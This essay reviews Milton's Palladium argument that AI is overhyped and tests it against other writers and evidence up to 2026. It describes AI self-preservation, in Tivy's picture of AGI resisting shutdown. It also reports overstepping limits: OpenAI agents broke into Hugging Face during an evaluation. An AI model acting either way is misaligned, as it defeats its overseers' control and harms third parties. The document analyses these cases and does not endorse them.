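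Many of these companies had not chosen the label either. The Quint, citing Forbes, reports that third-party analytics sites had often applied it, though MMC's head of research thought most of the companies would have known. They had little reason to object, since start-ups with the label attracted 15 to 50 percent more funding, according to HEC Paris, a French business school. That the label was applied loosely and helped companies raise money still supports Milton's argument, but the MMC report does not show that two in five companies were pretending to use AI.

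The source also fits poorly with his cartel theory. According to Barclays' *New research from MMC Ventures identifies ‘the age of the AI entrepreneur’* (2019), MMC had put half the capital it invested over the previous two years into AI companies, and it launched the report with the bank. A loyal cartel member would have kept quiet about the doubtful cases. But an investor can profit by showing that it can tell the real AI companies from the others, and Milton leaves out this incentive.

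Scale AI, his largest example, supplies AI developers with human-labeled data. Milton writes that it "hires about 240,000 workers" through an in-house agency called Remotasks. Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington’s AI whisperer* (2023) gives the same number, but for people who earn money on the platform, who are gig workers rather than employees. Fortune (2024) puts the number in Africa and Asia at only "tens of thousands".

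Milton also says Scale has a "$7.3 billion market cap". That was its valuation in 2021, according to The Week's *Alexandr Wang*, though Scale was private and so had no market capitalization in the usual sense. The figure was probably too high by mid-2023, when Forbes estimated that the chief executive's 15 percent stake was worth about $630 million and Scale argued for $890 million, according to Semafor. Those figures imply that the company was worth $4.2 billion or $5.9 billion.

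Milton is right that Scale kept its two brands apart. Their websites did not mention each other, and workers who spoke to The Verge were largely unaware of the connection. But Scale did not hide its human labor from customers, since that was what it sold. One of its executives told Semafor that human feedback was "the really critical piece" in making AI useful. Milton thought investors would find an outsourcing service much less attractive than an AI company. In June 2025, however, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, according to Contrary Research. Meta was presumably paying in part for Scale's chief executive, who moved to Meta under the deal, but it almost certainly knew that Scale relied on human workers.

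The evidence from France is stronger than Milton's own source, a founder's joke that Madagascar leads French AI. Researchers writing in The Conversation interviewed 30 founders and employees at 22 Paris firms and found that most of the data work went to contractors in Madagascar. Workers there mostly earned between 96 and 126 euros a month. In *The problem with annotation*, Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023) studied a canteen checkout terminal and a system for spotting shoplifters, and concluded that commercial AI was moving service work abroad rather than automating it. The study covers only two products, but its conclusion is close to Milton's view that AI reorganizes labor.

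His examples still mix two kinds of work. The friend's intern and Google's callers did the job that the software was supposed to do, and a company that relies on such stand-ins doesn't yet have the product it advertises. People who label images for a self-driving car help build a system that may later run without them, so a company that pays for labeled data may have the product it advertises. The size of Scale's workforce therefore shows how much labor it took to make these systems, but not how much it takes to run them.

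### Silicon Valley, Washington and Beijing

Milton thinks each center of power sees AI through its own concerns, in a way that would expand its own power. Silicon Valley treats AI as a successor to human workers and perhaps to humanity. Washington treats it as a security question, and in China it becomes part of the Communist Party's system for monitoring the population. Silicon Valley is "upstream" of the others because it does much of the advanced research and has the most explicit philosophies. Distance weakens the effect, and he contrasts the Valley with IBM, an older New York company that drily reports who is using what. (IBM sells AI too, of course.)

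Scale's dealings with Washington suggest that influence also runs the other way. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, twice briefed the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Semafor reports that the company spent over $1 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Wang offered to help lawmakers compete with China, which they already cared about, rather than asking them to believe in superhuman machines.

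Milton's description of China is too narrow. MMC Ventures reported in 2019 that China led the world in adopting AI, and that twice as many enterprises in Asia as in North America had adopted it. It cited government engagement as one reason. In 2020 Milton credited Beijing with using markets and local experiments to strengthen the whole country, but in 2023 he does not consider whether it might treat AI the same way.

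### When investors share a story

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices carry information because people trade on what they privately know. Milton accepts this for an ordinary market but thinks hype breaks the mechanism, because if enough investors act on the same story, the price mostly reflects that story.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 investors each estimate a company's value with a standard error of 20, and that the price is the average of their estimates. If their errors are independent, most of the error cancels out, and the average has a standard error of 20 divided by the square root of 100, which is 2. Now suppose that they all read the same enthusiastic articles, so that the correlation between any two errors is 0.5. The variance of the average is then 20² × (0.5 + 0.5/100), or 202, and its standard error is about 14. Adding more investors doesn't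 remove the error they share, so the average of these 100 estimates is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

This supports Milton's claim that a price can be a poor guide even when many people set it, but it does not show that the price is too high. Correlation measures how closely errors move together, not their direction, so the average is as likely to be 14 too low as 14 too high. The calculation would be the same if investors all shared an unjustified contempt for AI.

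Milton needs to explain why investors' shared error would make prices too high rather than too low. His explanation, that promoters gain from optimism, is a decent one. He adds that informed investors may not correct a bubble, citing George Soros's remark that he rushes to buy when he sees one forming. The argument works better for start-ups than for companies on the stock market, because a skeptic can bet against a listed company but usually can't bet against a private one. Yet Milton's main example of an inflated price is the chipmaker Nvidia, a listed company that had added $700 billion in market value in 2023 and traded at almost 20 times its expected revenue. That multiple shows that buyers expected rapid growth. To show that they were wrong, Milton would have needed his own estimate of Nvidia's future sales.

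Milton uses Twitter to extend his argument from prices to the wider economy. Musk's bet that the company could lose 80 percent of its staff "seems to have paid off", so Milton infers that high tech valuations had let it hire five times as many people as it needed. If Twitter is typical, he reasons, misallocated capital is a disorder in the global economy. But the app staying online is weak evidence that those employees were unnecessary, since they also sold advertising, moderated posts and worked on new features. Twitter was also only one company, and not an AI company.

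Milton worries less about a crash than about years of money and talent going to the wrong places, and he thinks AI might be "an economic and industrial net negative". That is possible, but judging it requires an estimate of what the same resources would have done elsewhere, and he offers none. He also says that a crash would not end deep learning, just as the dot-com crash did not end the internet. If so, some of what investors overpaid for would remain useful, and he should subtract its value from the loss.

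### Work and institutions

Milton asked five people about AI's effects on jobs: a film post-production worker and a music producer with experience in Montreal, an investment manager, and two lawyers at mid-size offices. None expected a catastrophe. The film worker said that storyboarding schedules, once three to six months, had already shrunk to a month or less, and that employers had merged many jobs. The producer doubted that a model trained on other models' images would make better art. One lawyer thought firms might need fewer support staff, while the other had not seen this happen.

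Milton concludes that AI will move people into more useful roles rather than simply replace them. The investment manager's forecast was harsher, guessing that finance firms might hire a quarter as many junior analysts and pay them $120,000 instead of $60,000. That would eliminate three in four junior jobs and halve the junior payroll. Milton interviewed no junior analysts or legal secretaries, the people most likely to lose their jobs. The forecast is also a problem for Milton's 2021 theory that people become founders by working their way through a whole field, because someone has to give them their first job in it.

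Milton's broadest premise is that AI works "downstream" of lasting patterns in society. He expects institutions to keep growing and decaying, and bureaucracies to keep trying to expand. He also expects principal-agent conflict to continue, with people pursuing their own aims over those of the people they act for. He says deep learning has not produced "even a theoretical pathway" to changing the most basic norms of society or institutions.

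These conflicts will probably persist, but they can still change a great deal. A minister who can have software check every file still has to worry about disobedient officials, but may need fewer officials and catch more of the disobedient ones. Milton gave a real example in his 2020 Palladium essay, where he credited programmers' tools with improving what the Taiwanese state could do. Politics came first in Taiwan, as he would expect, but the tools then changed how the government worked.

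He also does not answer the people who think they have found such a pathway. He mentions Ray Kurzweil's Singularity, a predicted takeoff in machine intelligence, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to halt AI development, if necessary by bombing rogue data centers. Milton says that enthusiasts and alarmists share three assumptions: that minds are mechanical and so can be engineered, that either AI or humans must eventually dominate, and that this may happen within our lifetime. He is right about that, but he does not argue against any of the three.

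### What he says about governing AI

Milton asks people who care about important problems to build "an independent epistemic environment", with correct information and sane models of the world. He thinks it need not involve many people at first, because good analysis usually happens in small groups. He proposes no law, regulator or safety measure.

The example of the invented investors partly supports him. Ten independent estimates would have an error of about 6, compared with 14 for the crowd of 100. But the members have to be independent of one another as well as of Silicon Valley, and people who choose to work closely together often agree from the start.

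Rees, rather than Milton, raised catastrophic risk in *The Institutions of Science With Lord Martin Rees*, an interview that Milton published in Palladium in December 2022. When Milton asked the astronomer about sitting in the House of Lords, Rees replied that he had used the position to campaign for preventing catastrophes, including those that could follow from the misuse, by error or design, of increasingly powerful cyber, AI and biotechnologies. Milton did not pursue this, and next asked which fields of knowledge deserved more attention. He had shown interest in dangerous technology in general, though, by questioning Rees closely about how the physicist Joseph Rotblat won politicians over to nuclear disarmament.

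Another of Rees's answers counts against Milton's essay of the following summer. During Britain's mad cow disease scare, the government's science adviser expected about 100 deaths but could not say that the chance of a million was below one percent. Rees thought this justified measures that later looked excessive, just as nobody regrets insuring a house that doesn't burn down. A one percent chance of a million deaths averages out to 10,000 deaths. By the same reasoning, even if most claims about AI are hype, a government might still need to prepare for the few that are not. Milton's case is about AI's overall value, so it doesn't rebut this argument.

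Anything more specific has to come from his earlier essays on the state. The following are inferences from those essays, and Milton has not endorsed any of them as AI policy:

- The government would recruit people who can build and test AI systems and give them real authority, as Taiwan did with its civic hackers.
- Cities could try out uses of AI under something like special-zone status, and the national government would spread the ones that worked. It would not plan those uses in detail, because the necessary knowledge is local.
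- Officials would publish independent tests of AI products. Milton praised the White House in 2020 for helping to open up research on the coronavirus, and public test results would answer his later complaint that buyers have only hype to go on.
- The state would pay for risky early research and keep enough expertise of its own to avoid depending on contractors.
- Regulators would be slow to demand approval in advance, since Milton blamed emergency authorization rules for holding back manufacturers of COVID-19 tests.

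The last inference is the weakest, because advanced AI may be one of the technologies that Milton thinks require a state monopoly. If so, the government would need much tighter control over AI than he wanted it to have over test kits.

Recruitment would be difficult for a different reason. Taiwan could draw on volunteers, but an American government would have to hire many of its experts on the most advanced models from the companies that sell those models, and Milton accuses that industry of distorting everyone's judgment.

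## The AI argument tested: other Palladium writers and evidence up to December 2026

A week after Milton's essay on AI hype, Palladium published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* (Tivy, 2023), which contradicts Milton's main conclusion without mentioning Milton. It calls AI a promising program "that will probably kill us all". Both essays appeared in the magazine's winter print issue, *Silicon Nemesis*, which collected conflicting views of AI (Palladium, 2023). In *Make Yourself Human Again*, a talk to Mormon transhumanists, Tivy (2024) says he edited that issue.

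Palladium had printed both kinds of article before. In March 2019 it ran Pasha Kamyshev's piece on why machine learning in the courts was mostly hype, and that December it ran Kamyshev's complaint that America's AI strategy lacked ambition. Between the two, it published Tivy's interview with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn about the risk that AI poses to human dominance.

### Tivy on general intelligence

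Tivy agrees with Milton about more than his title suggests. He thinks AI without general intelligence amounts to software, and he calls ChatGPT a tool. He worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could form its own view of the world, plan, and defend itself against people trying to switch it off.

Tivy's case that AGI is possible starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's 1956 conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Milton had not answered this claim, and Tivy defends it. He argues that neither computers nor people can calculate the best possible action in every environment. People approximate, and a machine only has to approximate better than they do. In 2023, Tivy thought engineers already had the robots and most of the computing power and lacked only the key ideas, which might arrive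 the next day or take decades.

Tivy argues that AGI systems could then run mines and factories with robot workers and design better versions of both. People would be left with roles such as owning things and collecting entitlements, and they would keep those roles only if they could defend them by force or if the machines wanted them to. He trusts neither protection. Engineers normally make a system safe by letting it fail, switching it off and trying again, which doesn't work if the system is smarter than they are and resists. A smarter system will also find more unwanted ways to meet its stated goal. He doubts force would protect people either, because classes that no longer do the important work eventually lose their position.

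Tivy offers the "theoretical pathway" to changing society's basic norms that Milton could not find in deep learning. Milton's own theory makes this pathway hard to dismiss, because if machines produced a society's surplus wealth and decided how to use it, they would meet his 2021 definition of an elite except that they would not be human.

Tivy claims too much, though, when he says that human obsolescence and probable extinction follow "under any reasonable set of assumptions". Many European aristocrats lost their military and political functions but kept their houses. Humanity could likewise lose power and do badly without being wiped out. His better point is that people would then depend on the goodwill of something they could not overrule. This leads him to alignment, the attempt to make AI pursue human aims.

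### Two arguments against alignment

Miya Perry, a psychology researcher and executive coach, thinks people working on alignment have asked the wrong question. In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, Perry (2023) objects to the phrase "human values" because it suggests a fixed list that somebody could discover and give to a machine. She argues that what people call their values comes from experience, upbringing and "not a little trauma", and changes when their surroundings do. In her example, someone who keeps seeking out abusive relationships might sincerely say they want to feel safe and loved, but they have learned a damaged idea of love. A machine that took the answer at face value could help them find another abuser.

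Perry would rather build AI that helps people notice choices they have been missing. She imagines Jimmy, who comes home miserable because a girl didn't laugh at his jokes. A chatbot diary asks him for five or six other times he felt the same way, then asks what they have in common. Jimmy gradually sees that "I'm not worth people's time" is a habit of thought rather than a fact. The chatbot isn't an agent, and Perry thinks it doesn't need to be one. It gives no advice and needs no theory of human values.

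This is a good argument against writing down humanity's values once and for all. It is much weaker against a more modest kind of alignment, which only requires a system to do what its users ask and stop when they tell it to. Jimmy's chatbot should meet at least that standard. A diary that learned to keep him talking by keeping him miserable would be badly aligned, even if its designers had few goals in mind. Perry partly concedes this when she says the chatbot's trainers would influence it significantly. She also assumes that people can decline to make AI into an agent, which was easier to believe in 2023.

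Tivy's argument is more mathematical. Palladium published his *God Hates Singletons* in December 2023 with the summary that alignment is impossible "because agency is inherently unstable". A singleton is an AI system that controls the world and prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival. In his talk the following April, Tivy argued that slowing AI down brings only temporary relief, because somebody will eventually build the dangerous version, so lasting safety requires a singleton. The singleton would have to keep its original purpose indefinitely, so its designers would want proof that it will never go wrong, and Tivy doubts that such a proof can exist.

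He relies here on Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It applies to any set of axioms that a computer could list, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and that is consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction. Nobody can prove that such axioms are consistent using only the axioms themselves. An AI that reasons from them therefore can't use them to certify that its own reasoning is sound.

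The theorem doesn't prove as much as Tivy wants it to. A system that cannot prove its own consistency may still be consistent, and mathematicians can often prove the consistency of one system by using a stronger one. Engineers also trust many machines without a proof of this kind. Tivy made a similar allowance himself in August 2023, when he argued that perfect intelligence is uncomputable but that a good approximation would do. He doesn't explain why a good approximation of alignment wouldn't do. He could answer that one failure by a singleton would be permanent, so "nearly always safe" is not good enough. He also points out that human beings prove general intelligence is possible, whereas nothing comparable shows that a mind can stay aligned forever. Those are reasons for serious doubt, but they don't prove that lasting alignment is impossible.

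In August 2023 Tivy presented a political choice between replacing humanity and stopping AGI, but by November he had rejected both sides. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), which shares its title with his later talk, describes acceleration as "embracing extinction" and prevention as a way of turning humanity into a dogma. In the talk, he told his listeners to stop worrying about AI and increase their own power to act. This advice is odd because he had just told them that AGI is "existentially deadly", and one obvious use of their power to act would be to try to prevent it.

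In the talk, Tivy also in effect replies to Milton, although he names nobody. He calls one of the four main positions on AI "denialism", the view that McCarthy's conjecture is false or unimportant, and complains that its defenders offer general skepticism instead of a worldview in which AGI would be impossible. Milton fits this description fairly well, because his theory of institutions, though developed, covers what people do with tools and very little of what a tool might become.

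In September 2023, Palladium announced an AI Conclave, a month-long "pop-up campus" in Spain that November to study the biggest questions about AI. The magazine planned to host it with a group called Wild Studios and offered scholarships. The plan closely resembles the small, independent circle of thinkers that Milton had asked for seven weeks earlier. But Tivy and another editor, Matt Ellison, presented it on the podcast with Skinner Layne of Wild Studios, and the announcement doesn't connect it with Milton's essay.

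### American and Chinese AI in 2026

By 2026 Palladium's writers were arguing about what governments should do with powerful AI. In August, Palladium published *American AI May Not Survive Chinese Open-Source* by Daniel Francis, who runs Abel Police, an AI company that serves law enforcement. Francis was responding to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. K3 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. According to Francis, it performed about as well on benchmarks as Fable, from the American company Anthropic. The American government had restricted Fable for fear that people would use it as a cyber weapon. K3 came out a week after Fable returned to the market.

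Francis thinks Chinese labs may have caught up by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This costs far less than building a model from scratch. If rivals can copy every model an American company sells, private investors may stop paying for new ones. Francis therefore wants Washington to help pay for the most advanced models and keep their full abilities for the government and its partners, while the public gets weaker versions. He concedes that these measures may be unnecessary, because customers may keep preferring American models.

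His proposal resembles one Milton took from Mariana Mazzucato in 2019, that the state should fund research that private investors won't. It also has the weakness Milton saw in outsourcing. A government that pays for models without being able to build or judge them would depend on a few suppliers, much as Britain depended on G4S.

Milton's description of Washington has held up better than his description of Beijing. His view that Washington treats AI as a security question fits Francis's plan well. But the monitoring of Chinese citizens that Milton emphasized has nothing to do with China giving capable models away to foreigners, which Francis reads as economic competition. In October 2026, Palladium published Max Bessler's argument that a market split between premium American models and cheap Chinese ones could deprive Washington of a tool for economic coercion.

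Milton has not joined this discussion in Palladium, where his last signed piece appeared in November 2023. None of the eighteen articles on the magazine's front page in November 2026 is his, but about a third concern AI. This share is some evidence against his forecast that people would stop thinking of many deep learning tools as AI once the tools had found their "functional niches" and become unremarkable, although he may still be right about simpler products such as traffic-monitoring software.

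### Is AI worth much less than the hype?

Milton wrote that the real value of deep learning was "far lower than the hype suggests". Francis reports that the leading labs' valuations were approaching $1 trillion in 2026, but valuations can't settle the question, because Milton argued that hype distorts prices. A fairer test uses evidence from people who had no reason to exaggerate the technology's value.

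The American government's restriction on Fable is evidence of this kind, since officials who keep a product off the market are not trying to sell it. Francis also reports that the military had used language models for targeting in Iran, and that US Cyber Command's AI budget had grown by 2,660 percent in a year. That increase reflects what officials expect from AI rather than what it has delivered, and the budget may have started small. Milton might add that security agencies have their own reasons to exaggerate.

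He would find it harder to explain away an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Francis expects public anxiety about AI to grow once an agent finds and exploits an unknown software flaw where more is at stake.

In this break-in, the software did far more than its makers had asked, and no person was secretly doing the work. Milton's low estimate of the technology rested on how much human support it needed and on his view that people thought the tools more advanced than they were. That estimate has proved wrong, although a break-in is not an economic benefit and doesn't show whether the money invested in AI would have done more good elsewhere.

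### Will the technology outlast its bubbles?

Milton expected AI to go through "more than one bubble" and survive each one. He gave no dates, so a year without a crash can't disprove his prediction. In August 2026, Francis still described the leading labs as remarkably well funded.

Francis does identify a way investors could lose their money even though the technology works. He writes that research and training can make up more than half of a major lab's spending on computing, with the rest going on serving customers. Suppose the share is half, and a rival serves an equally good open-weight model at the same running cost. The lab then has to charge twice as much as the rival to cover its computing bill, or two and a half times as much if the share is 60 percent. The rival could even be an American cloud company, because anyone can run the model.

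Milton did not foresee this. He expected investors to lose money because they had believed a story that exaggerated what the machines could do. In Francis's account, they lose it because the machines are good and easy to copy. That outcome would still fit Milton's forecast, and open weights make the technology more likely to survive, since people who have downloaded a model keep it if the company that made it goes bankrupt. The forecast can't be judged until prices collapse and we can see what remains in use.

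### Is work reorganized or replaced?

Milton contrasted AI that replaces people with AI that moves them into more useful roles. His own examples suggest the two are hard to separate. He mentions scriptwriters who feared that producers would hire them to edit ChatGPT's scripts instead of writing originals. Those writers would still have jobs, so a count of jobs would show no loss. But they would probably have less control over their work and less bargaining power, and people could disagree about whether their new role was more useful.

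The investment manager he interviewed said that large firms are full of "dead wood" and that machine learning could be the ideal excuse for getting rid of it without blaming anyone. If managers behave like this, we can't tell from a fall in junior hiring whether software took over the work. Ryan Khurana made a related argument in the same print issue as Milton. According to Palladium's summary, faith in the inevitability of AI leads to "irrational under-investment in people". If he is right, people can lose opportunities because of the hype even where the tools are no good.

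Researchers would need more than vacancy counts to test this properly. They would have to compare workers of the same age at the same firm, some in jobs that AI can do and some in jobs that it can't, and then follow those who left to see what they did next and what they earned. Milton would be right if most found better work, but if they took worse jobs or none, AI would have replaced them rather than reallocated them. We can't tell from his five interviews which of these is happening, and a firm's own explanation for its cuts is not much better evidence.

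Tivy's essay also suggests why an early result might not last. Reallocation requires work that people still do better than machines. Tivy notes that many industries already reserve human labor for tasks that need judgment, creativity or flexibility, and AGI would by definition be able to do those too. Milton's claim could be true of AI's first decade but not its second, and it can't yet be judged.

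### Do the old institutional patterns persist?

Milton's claim that AI would operate "downstream" of lasting institutional patterns has held up best so far.

Washington decided on a policy for Fable without much trouble, but it could carry the policy out only inside its own borders, which is a serious limitation when the product is a file that people can download. It could restrict an American company but not a Chinese one, and K3 made a comparable model available to everybody within a week of Fable's return.

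The break-in at Hugging Face was a principal-agent conflict of the kind Milton predicted would continue. OpenAI wanted to measure what its agents could do, and the agents attacked another company's platform. But here the disobedient agents were software. Milton wrote about people in institutions who use tools for their own purposes, and he assumed the tools would have none. A government can discipline an official by threatening a career or a pension, but it can't discipline a program that way, so some of the traditional remedies for these conflicts no longer work.
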